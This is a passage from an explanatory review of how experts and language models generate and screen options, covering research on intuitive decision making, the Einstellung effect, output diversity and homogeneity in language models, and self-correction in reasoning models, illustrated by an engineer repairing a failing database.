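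Only one of these experiments comes from outside games, and it covers work in which a poor choice can kill someone. In *Option generation and decision making in critical-care nursing*, Ward, Torof and colleagues (2010) compared high- and low-performing critical-care nurses in three simulated emergencies. The better nurses generated fewer options while assessing the patient, as take-the-first predicts. But the results also suggested that choosing an option generated later might lead to a better outcome.

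Ward and colleagues saw this as evidence against both take-the-first and the RPD model. It may also reflect a difference between the tasks. A handball clip freezes, so a player who thinks for longer learns nothing new about the situation. In nursing, as in much professional work, new information arrives while the person is deciding. A patient's condition changes and test results come back, so a nurse's third idea may rest on information that was not available for the first.

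### What comes to mind in everyday problems

People without special expertise also seem to start with their better ideas. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) gave 477 members of the public problems such as how to get an expensive medicine for a sick partner, or what to do when a friend turns up at a concert without a ticket. Participants listed six or eight possible actions for each problem.

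In one experiment, participants then rated how good their own options were, and in another, how rational they were. Average ratings fell steadily from the first option to the last in both experiments. The correlations between rating and position were above 0.9 in size, but Srinivasan and colleagues calculated them from the average rating at each position. The correlations therefore show that the typical list got worse as it went on, but they are much weaker evidence about any one person's list.

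Nobody checked whether the options would have worked. Srinivasan and colleagues also used a language model to score how positively each option was worded, so that they would depend less on people's opinions of their own ideas. Later options scored lower on this measure too. But positive wording is a weak measure of quality, and the scores had only a modest correlation (0.28) with people's own ratings. For example, one participant's first idea for a hiker with a trapped arm was to cut the arm off, which sounds terrible but could save the hiker's life.

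Different people's first ideas for a problem were fairly similar, but their later ideas diverged. Each person's later ideas also became more alike across problems. The participant who began with cutting off the arm went on to "do nothing" and "daydream", and also offered "do nothing" for an unrelated problem. Some of these later ideas were probably filler, because participants had to produce a fixed number of options, whereas take-the-first describes people who can stop when they like. A language model produces its list by a different process, so the order need not mean the same thing.

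Srinivasan and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, including ones by Bear and colleagues (2020) and Morris and colleagues (2021), that used narrower questions, such as what food people would most like for dinner. People considered only a few possibilities, and the ones that came to mind tended to have been valuable in the past, to be likely, or to be closely related in meaning to the question.

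This usually works well, because options that were valuable before are often valuable again. But an option with a good record will come to mind easily even when it doesn't suit the present case. This might happen with the reporting job for the engineer with the failing database.

### When a first option deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition help explain where take-the-first does well. The environment must have reliable cues, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Chess and handball meet both conditions because similar positions recur and players soon find out whether an action worked. Outcomes can still be uncertain, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of poker, where luck matters a great deal but skilled players can learn which moves improve their chances.

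Meeting the conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it. The players in the 2026 chess study had the same game to learn from as the masters, and most had probably played it for years, but their first moves were not clearly better than their later ones. A reviewer deciding how far to trust someone's first idea therefore needs to know both whether people can learn to solve that kind of problem and how well this person has done on it.

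The engineer's first thought is more reliable for some causes than for others. A late reporting job stalls the orders in much the same way each time, and stopping it shows within minutes whether it was the cause, so an engineer who has done this often has good reason to trust their first thought. A failing disk may come up only once in several years, with different symptoms each time, which gives the engineer little chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein warned that people can't reliably judge an intuition by how confident they feel, so the engineer may be just as sure about the disk as about the reporting job.

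## How experts screen options and what they miss

The engineer with the failing database thought of stopping the reporting job but never mentioned repairing the storage volume. The engineer may have considered the repair and quickly ruled it out, or may never have thought of it. Researchers have described two ways in which experienced people rule out options early without comparing them with each other. They imagine carrying out a single option to see whether it would work, or they reject any option that conflicts too badly with their standards.

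### Mental simulation

In the RPD model, people with enough time use mental simulation to decide whether to carry out an action, repair it or drop it. Klein and colleagues give an example from a forest fire. The staff in charge planned to move crews to and from the fire line along a key road. One of them noticed that a slight shift in the wind could quickly bring the fire across it. The others agreed, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one. They only had to judge whether the first road would work with this fire and this wind, and did not list the strengths and weaknesses of the two roads. If the danger had been smaller, they might have kept the road and repaired the plan, perhaps by posting a lookout.

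The method depends on somebody knowing what could go wrong. If nobody had thought about the wind, the first road would have passed. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that people may lack the experience to spot pitfalls, and that a workable answer is sometimes not enough. Battle orders have to be written quickly, so a satisfactory version will do. But anticipating the enemy means finding the worst thing they might do, and relying on recognition for that can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

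### Image theory and the compatibility test

In the same book, the psychologist Lee Roy Beach presented image theory, in which screening is a check against standards. Beach's "images" are three bodies of knowledge that limit the decisions a person is willing to make. The value image contains principles, such as always meeting the payroll on time. The trajectory image contains the goals the person has adopted, and the strategic image contains the plans for reaching them.

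An option violates one of these standards if it contradicts it, prevents it or otherwise gets in its way. In the compatibility test, each violation is all-or-none and carries a weight for its importance. The total is

*V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ*

where *w* is the weight of a standard and *v* is 1 if the option violates it and 0 if it doesn't. (Beach scores a violation as −1, which changes only the sign.) The person rejects the option if *V* exceeds a fixed threshold.

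Suppose the engineer has four standards: lose no confirmed orders (weight 5), keep the shop open (3), get orders moving within an hour (2) and spend nothing without approval (1). The threshold is 4.

| Repair | Violations | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore last night's backup | Loses today's orders (5), takes over an hour (2) | 7 | Rejected |
| Stop accepting orders and repair the storage volume | Closes the shop (3), takes over an hour (2) | 5 | Rejected |
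| Move to a larger machine | Takes over an hour (2), costs money (1) | 3 | Passes |
| Stop the reporting job | None | 0 | Passes |

Simon's version of screening rejected an option for a single failure, so it would have rejected the larger machine too. Beach's test allows minor violations until their total is too large.

Benefits don't count in the test, so repairing the storage volume would fail even if it were the only way to save the data. The totals also depend on what the engineer believes is wrong. An engineer who was sure the disk was failing would see leaving it in service as a threat to confirmed orders, so just stopping the reporting job would score 5 and fail. According to Beach, when no plan is satisfactory, the person has to revise or abandon the goal. If the engineer gave up on keeping the shop open, the total for repairing the storage volume would fall to 2.

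If several options pass screening, the person chooses among them using the profitability test, Beach's collective term for all the methods people use to pick the most promising option. If only one passes, they adopt it without comparison. Presumably nobody calculates weighted scores during an outage, and Beach noted that many decisions "almost seem to make themselves" because an option so clearly fits or clashes with the person's standards.

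### Why an option is missing

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people reject candidates before they list any. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises six years of experiments on what people do before they decide, some of them on hypotheses rather than options. In one task, people rejected about two hypotheses as inconsistent with the facts before they found one that fitted. They were aware of some of these rejections.

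It matters to a reviewer whether an expert rejected a missing option or never thought of it. The absence of the storage repair is evidence against it only if the engineer, who knows the system, considered it and found something wrong with it.

Asking the engineer may not settle the matter. Raanan Lipshitz, another contributor to Klein and colleagues' book, suggested that people may structure some problems neatly only after they have made a decision, to justify it. An engineer asked why they didn't repair the storage volume can probably think of a sensible reason on the spot, and may believe they had it in mind all along.

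### Chess masters and the familiar solution

Sometimes people don't think of a good option because another one came to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In an experiment by Luchins (1942), people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same long method. More than 80% then missed a much shorter method on the next two puzzles.

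Those people had practised for only a few minutes. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) looked for the same effect in people with years of experience. Chess players saw a position that White could win by smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that all young players learn. White could also force a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had to find the shortest win and had no time limit. Those who missed the three-move win then saw an almost identical position, with one bishop moved so that only that win remained. Three groups of weaker players saw only this second position.

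| Group | Players | Average rating | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 2,554 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 2,443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 2,305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 2,129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 1,895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1,677 | Not tested | 13% |
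| Class C | 8 | 1,506 | Not tested | 0% |

Every master who missed the short win found it once the familiar one was gone. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by matching groups by performance. Masters given the position with the familiar solution did about as well as Class B players given the position without it. They concluded that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points, which is roughly the gap between a strong master and an ordinary club player.

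A second experiment, with 36 other experts and four more positions, gave a similar result. This makes the estimate less shaky, since it no longer rests on a single position, and matching 0% with 0% is weak evidence of the size of a gap. With the familiar solution present, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. With it removed, the three weaker groups scored 91%, 66% and 47%. On a fifth, easier position, all 36 experts found the best move.

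In the first experiment, all the players noticed the smothered mate and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players had searched. The familiar solution worked, so those who failed had no sign that they had missed anything.

Other experts underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong players and asked how many others would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did.

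In a third experiment, experts made the other kind of omission: they considered the right option and rejected it. Twelve specialists in one chess opening saw three positions. In the first, a standard plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which made the plan a mistake. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan correct again. All 12 solved the first two positions, but only four, all grandmasters, solved the third. Most players mentioned the right plan and discarded it. An engineer could make the same mistake by refusing to switch to the standby copy because it was out of date last year, even though a colleague has since fixed it.

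The best players were the least susceptible in all three experiments, so experience does not simply make people rigid. The experiments used positions chosen for their tempting second-best answer, so the results don't indicate how often such positions arise in ordinary games. They show that an expert can know how to find a better option, look for it and still miss it. A language model's suggestion might keep someone from finding a better one in the same way.

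### How incomplete people's lists are

Gettys, Pliske and colleagues' main study, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987), measured how much people leave out when they list actions. Students at the University of Oklahoma imagined that they were representatives on a committee dealing with the campus parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every idea, good or bad. The researchers pooled the ideas and had people rate their worth.

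A typical student listed about 11 actions, two or three of them good enough to be serious candidates. The pool contained at least 25 that good. Nearly two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested improving the campus transit services, the highest-rated action.

The students hardly noticed the gap. In a follow-up study, they typically estimated they had missed about three good solutions. Offering up to a dollar for each good idea made no appreciable difference, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the gap.

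Much of what they missed was probably already in memory. In another experiment, people listed actions until they could think of no more, then received hints. General hints, such as finding more parking without building any, led to an average of 3.4 more kinds of action, compared with 1.3 for specific examples of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together.

Comparing one person's ideas with a group's pooled ideas is a severe test, because almost anyone will have fewer ideas than a group. Nobody tried the actions, and several of the 25 may have been different ways to do much the same thing. But these limitations don't explain why the students thought they had missed only about three good solutions.

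In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could attract and keep good graduate students, a subject they knew well. They produced an average of 26 distinct actions each, and the best students came close to matching the pooled list. Expertise may not explain this result, because the same students also did well on a problem outside their field, how a penniless foreign student who was not allowed to work could get by. On that problem, they covered an average of 5.0 of the main types of solution, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates.

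The graduate students also scored almost twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that this ability, known as divergent thinking, was the more likely cause. However, the graduate students had spent hours on the first problem, so practice may have helped them.

The closest evidence on working experts is again about hypotheses. Gettys reported that car mechanics suggested about as many possible faults as non-experts, and that both groups overestimated how complete their lists were. In another study, university curriculum advisors saw courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. Their lists had a 51% chance of including the right subject, compared with 48% for students' lists. Listing every subject with more than a 2% chance of being right would have raised the chance of including the right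 one to 91%. An expert who considers only half of the plausible causes will probably miss the actions that would deal with the others.

### Organisations that considered one idea

Managers often consider only one option even when they have months to decide. Paul Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, examined 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. Nutt interviewed the person responsible and other key participants, then followed each decision for two years to see whether the organisation put it to use. Managers began in one of four ways:

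| How managers began | Share of decisions | In full use | Sustained for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a ready-made idea | 37% | 42% | 56% |
| Analysed a problem | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Set an objective and searched for ways to meet it | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Showed that performance fell short of a new norm | 7% | 92% | 96% |

Managers who adopted a ready-made idea did not look for another. During an energy crisis, for example, an air-conditioning manufacturer agreed to develop a part called a heat wheel for another company's solar heat pump. It searched for a suitable material for eight years without finding one. In that time, the chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without the wheel or to find another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. He dropped the project only when energy became cheaper.

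The managers who set an objective did better, but this is only a correlation, and Nutt measured whether organisations used a decision, not whether it was good. By that measure, a bad computer system that stays in use for years counts as a success, and the heat pump counts as a failure even though abandoning it was probably wise. Managers who took the most successful approach also spent a lot of time persuading key people that change was necessary, which may explain its high rates as much as any wider search for options does.

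### When a missed option matters

Field researchers have replied to the laboratory studies. Klein and colleagues pointed out that experimenters often test people who know little about the task, give them plenty of time and ask for choices with no consequences after the session. They also cited two studies in which training in analytical methods improved people's decisions only when they had enough time. Lipshitz thought researchers could learn little about high-stakes decisions from contrived laboratory tasks.

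This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about fire officers from students' ideas about parking. It is weaker against the chess experiments, which tested experts at their own game. The players in the first experiment had as long as they wanted, and time pressure would probably not have helped them find the shorter win. Higher stakes might have made them search for longer, since Lipshitz suggested that people hesitate more before high-stakes decisions. But he also suggested that they are less likely to abandon such decisions once made, which would make a poor first choice harder to correct. Nutt's managers were making real decisions for their own organisations, and many still considered only one idea.

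The field researchers also argue that missing an option matters little if the first one works. The first chess experiment supports this, because both solutions won by force and missing the shorter one only added two moves. A fire officer who stops to list every option, however, may lose control of the fire.

Further search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a better option, multiplied by how much better it would be, is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose the first workable repair is worth 6, and ten more minutes of thought would give a 30% chance of finding one worth 10. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. The engineer should act now if ten minutes of stalled orders would mean a loss of 3, but should keep looking if the loss would be close to zero. But people have to estimate the chance of finding something better themselves, and Gettys's students missed far more good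 ideas than they thought they had.

Acting on the first workable option therefore makes most sense when delay does serious harm, the situation is familiar, any workable action will do and the results appear quickly enough to correct a mistake. Many fires and equipment failures are like this. Searching for more options makes most sense when there is time, the choice will last for years and the best option may be much better than an adequate one, as in Nutt's organisations. It also makes sense when a situation looks familiar but differs in some important way, though the difference is hard for the person deciding to notice.

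Both kinds of decision can arise from the same incident. While orders are stalled, the engineer has good reason to stop the reporting job at once, because doing so takes a minute and is easy to reverse. The next morning, the team has to decide how to prevent another failure. Somebody will probably suggest running the job at three in the morning, but the team has time to think of a better option.

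## How a language model produces options and why they cluster

When the engineer asks a language model how to repair the failing database, the model samples one answer from a probability distribution over possible answers. The prompt, including the wording of the question and any log files, determines that distribution. Models tend to concentrate the probability on a few answers, so repeating the same request often produces similar options. Training on people's preferences seems to be part of the reason, though researchers disagree about how similar the answers are.

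### From a prompt to an answer

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer *y* with tokens *y₁*, *y₂*, *y₃* and so on:

*p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ given y₁) × p(y₃ given y₁ and y₂) × …*

A model can therefore be able to suggest a repair and still almost never suggest it. If an answer mentions the reporting job with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* separate answers is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, a hundred answers give a chance of just under 10%. Pasting in the schedule of regular jobs would probably help the engineer more than asking again, because it changes the distribution the answers are drawn from.

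The unevenness is easiest to see in questions where every answer is equally good. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that the model Qwen3 picked Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Newer models do this too. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city.

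Raising the temperature setting, which makes the token probabilities more equal, is a poor way to reduce clustering. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and explained why. A typical distribution has a few very probable tokens and a long tail that mixes sensible and nonsensical ones. A higher temperature takes probability away from the leading tokens, but much of it goes to the nonsensical ones.

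Software can cut off the tail by sampling only from tokens above some rank. To test such cutoffs, the researchers took unfinished answers, tried different candidates for the next token, and had the model complete each answer. A second model then judged whether the completed answers made sense. Sensible tokens turned up far down the ranking, so every cutoff either excluded some of them or let in nonsense. Larger models did only slightly better.

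These losses compound as an answer gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten steps, the model can still produce only about 11% of the good answers.

The researchers' definition of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable. This suits naming random cities better than recommending repairs, because an adviser who recommended every workable repair equally often would be very diverse but not very useful.

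### One list or many separate answers

The engineer could ask for one repair in each of ten new conversations, or for ten repairs in a single reply. Separate conversations give independent draws, so the most probable repair is likely to come up repeatedly. In a single reply, the earlier items affect the later ones. Lists in ordinary text seldom repeat an item, so the second repair usually differs from the first.

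The same dependence can also make neighbouring items more alike. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines a list of 200 fictional city names in which items 66 to 69 were Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. Once the model had started on the seasons, it went through all four. Some newer models divide a list of 50 items into five themed groups of ten without being asked. Something similar may explain why three of the six database repairs were so alike.

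Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the two methods directly. They collected 50 answers per question, using open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots and 18 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. One program decided which answers were really different, and another scored their quality. The results below are for a model picked at random for each question:

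| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many answers as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Listing doubled the number of different answers and lowered their average quality, but the total quality of all the different answers was still higher. Some of the drop in average quality may be because listed answers are shorter. On another set of questions, answers in long lists were only about a third as long as those given one at a time. Answers that short could lack the detail a reviewer needs to judge a repair.

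Liu and colleagues also found that answers later in a list were worse. Lists that members of the public wrote for Srinivasan and colleagues showed a similar decline, but this is weak evidence of a common cause, because both teams asked for long lists, which are likely to end in filler.

A model's preference for the first option it listed doesn't prove that option is the best. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, the model tended to favour fictional city names from earlier in its own list, although no such name is objectively better than another.

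### How preference tuning narrows the distribution

When developers tune a model on people's preferences, one common method uses a reward function *r(y)* to estimate how much people would like answer *y*. The developers then look for a new distribution that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the original distribution *p*. They maximise

*average reward − β × distance from p*

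where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and *β* is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away. The solution is a standard result. The tuned probability of each answer is proportional to

*p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)*

A small *β* makes differences in reward count for more. If two repairs start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 1, a *β* of 0.5 makes the one with the higher reward about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Tuning is meant to shift probability this way, and the shift is useful as long as the reward tracks quality.

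Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the reward also tracks something else. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour a typical answer over an unusual one that is just as good. The original model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical an answer is, which gives

*r(y) = true usefulness + α × log p(y)*

where *α* is the weight that raters give to typicality. In the tuned distribution, the typicality term becomes exp(*α* log *p(y)*/*β*), which equals *p(y)* to the power *α/β*. Multiplying this by the original *p(y)* gives

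*p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)*

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is the same, so it cancels out and leaves the original distribution raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare answers to those that were already likely.

Suppose three equally good repairs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before tuning, and *α* is twice *β*, so the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives probabilities after tuning of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. An engineer who asks the original model ten separate times has an 89% chance of seeing the third repair at least once. With the tuned model, the chance of seeing this equally good repair is about 40%.

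To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated *α* was 0.57 using one untuned model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, and neither result could plausibly be due to chance.

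This is good evidence that *α* is positive, but weaker evidence of how strong the narrowing is. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may be clearer, so some of the measured bias may be good judgement. The researchers also measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 into the exponent would therefore not give a reliable figure for any real model.

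Preference tuning also accounts for only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues scored the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. The untuned model scored 45.4%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, poems written in response to a plain request scored 20.8%. Preference tuning lowered this to 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before preference tuning, at a stage that the typicality argument does not cover.

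Training data also affects how much diversity a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 versions of another open model family, Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. Two lines within the family went through the same sequence of training methods with different data and lost different amounts of diversity. The loss was in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and did not come from the format of writing out reasoning before an answer.

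### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A tuned model may still contain more variety than its usual answers show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such a model can write down sensible probabilities for a set of answers but does not pick them at those rates. It attributes this mismatch to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Presumably a model could write that each day of the week has a one-in-seven chance and still pick Wednesday most of the time.

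Zhang and colleagues turned this into a remedy called verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for, say, five answers with the probability of each, and can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold. They reasoned that narrowing pushes a model towards the most typical reply to any request, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes should get a varied set.

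In creative-writing tests, verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from plain requests. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", plain requests kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. Verbalized sampling produced one story about a friend's email, another about the last star going out and a third about a disc jockey who collapsed mid-song.

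The researchers also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

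Liu and colleagues found no general advantage in asking for probabilities. For each set of 50 answers to an open-ended question, they added up the quality of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked only to list answers and 8.7% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model's score fell from 10.0% to 9.2%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and made GPT-4o worse. These findings do not refute the original results, because the two teams used different tasks, prompts and measures. But a plain request for a list probably provides much of the benefit.

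The probabilities could mislead a reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the probabilities it wrote down closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. A figure of 40% beside a database repair might therefore reflect how often people write about that repair rather than how likely it is to work.

### Value bias

Models' answers may also lean towards what ought to be the case. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's answer as a mixture of what is usual and what is ideal, much like the one psychologists have found in what comes to people's minds. The researchers report this shift towards the ideal, or value bias, in areas including public health and economic trends.

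An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), sets out the method. The researchers asked GPT-4 three separate questions about a quantity, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. One question asked for the average (*A*), another for the ideal (*I*), and the third for the first number that came to mind, which they called the sample (*S*). Their measure of the shift is also called *α*, although it has nothing to do with the weight on typicality:

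*α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)*

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so *α* is positive whenever the sample falls on the ideal's side of the average. In one run, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. The sample is 1 hour below the average, so *α* is 1 hour, which is two-thirds of the distance from the average to the ideal.

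The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories. Random shifts would rarely produce that many (p = .033), but some values in the results table are very odd. For daily calories, the average was 2,400, the ideal was 2,000 and the sample was 3.7. For the amount people cheat on their taxes, the average was $508 and the sample was $2.88. In 26 of the 36 categories, the sample lay between 2.4 and 4.1, whatever the unit.

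GPT-4 seems to have given a small number almost regardless of the question. In 30 of the categories, such as lies told or minutes late, the ideal was lower than the average, so a small number usually counted as a shift towards the ideal. A program that answered 3.3 every time would have scored 26 out of 36, higher than GPT-4. GPT-4's score is therefore poor evidence of value bias.

A second test avoids this problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". Each prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn in one version from a bell curve centred on 45. Some prompts said that glubbing was healthy and gave higher grades to longer hours, others gave higher grades to shorter hours, and a control version had no grades. When Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average, its answers did not differ significantly from the listed hours in any version. But its answers shifted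 significantly towards the hours with higher grades when they asked for the first number that came to mind.

A habit of giving small numbers can't explain the result, because the same kind of list produced different samples when the grades changed. But requests for a repair seldom identify the good options as plainly as this prompt identified the good hours. The researchers write on their project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, that they don't yet know whether models get their ideals from the original training text or from later tuning. Some of the bias remained even when prompts told the model to correct for it.

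GPT-4 is now an old model, and the published version appeared in July 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. If the effect persists, a model may tend to suggest what a well-run company would do. For example, it may suggest switching to the standby copy, which is excellent advice if the company keeps that copy up to date.

### The dispute over how similar the answers are

Homogeneity is similarity among options, whether they come from repeated sampling of one model or from different models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported a great deal of both. They put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that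 point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

For the 25 models discussed in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

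A high similarity score means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers as theirs, and these scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that most of these pairs answer different questions. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen, even if the two share no ideas.

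The critics therefore looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the critics identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 in a test with settings meant to increase variety, which is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. In a revised text, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

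Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, which avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They used these counts to dispute the claim that the answers formed two main clusters, a river and a weaver. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Either pattern would offer little variety to someone looking for different options. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example exaggerates the general problem.

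The rare ideas matter because a different prompt might bring them out. The critics tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of answers with no classifiable idea also roughly doubled. There is clear evidence that rewording a prompt changes the text, but much weaker evidence that it adds ideas.

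Neither study had a sound human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. People, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a way round this by using answers that volunteers had written for an earlier public dataset. They gave 390 of the same prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The average similarities were:

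| Answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing different models with different people is the fairest test, since nobody asked the same volunteer 50 times. The models were more alike than the people in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. Switching to another model also appears to add more variety than asking the same one again, though less than asking another person.

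Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long. Accounting for length barely changed the single-model result, but the researchers did not report the same check for different models. The volunteers were members of the public, so the study does not show how much a group of database engineers would differ. Embeddings measure the similarity of texts, so part of the gap may come from a shared writing style.

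The studies give strong evidence that models' answers cluster, but the similarity scores exaggerate how much. The studies mostly cover writing and general questions, where variety is usually welcome. Ten good engineers might all recommend the same repair for a failing disk, and so should ten models. Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than agreement between engineers who worked independently, because the models may have learned from much of the same text.

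### First and later answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, have a chance to replace a poor first idea. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open-weight models and used another model to mark each point where the working reached a possible answer. They used the term "reflection" for everything after the first possible answer.

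More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would presumably help more.

Training on solutions with a lot of reflection did help, mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for nearly all of the difference, and later corrections added only 0.3 points.

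*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern even earlier in the process: when a model's first step of reasoning was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too. Some of this correlation is expected, because hard problems cause both kinds of mistake. Outside mathematics, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on an open-ended task. All of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may correct themselves more often.

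The results resemble take-the-first, but a handball player names a first option almost at once, while the models in Kang and colleagues' study had used between half and five-sixths of their tokens before they reached a first answer. That answer is closer to a chess player's move after several minutes of calculation. Take-the-first also predicts that later options will be worse, but in the mathematics results, the models mostly gave no different later answer, much as many of the young soccer players kept their first option because it was the only one they had listed.

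Confirming a correct first answer does no harm on a mathematics problem, which normally has only one correct answer. But a failing database may have several workable repairs of very different quality, and a model that spends the rest of its reasoning confirming the first one it finds could miss a better one, as the chess masters did once they had seen a familiar way to win.

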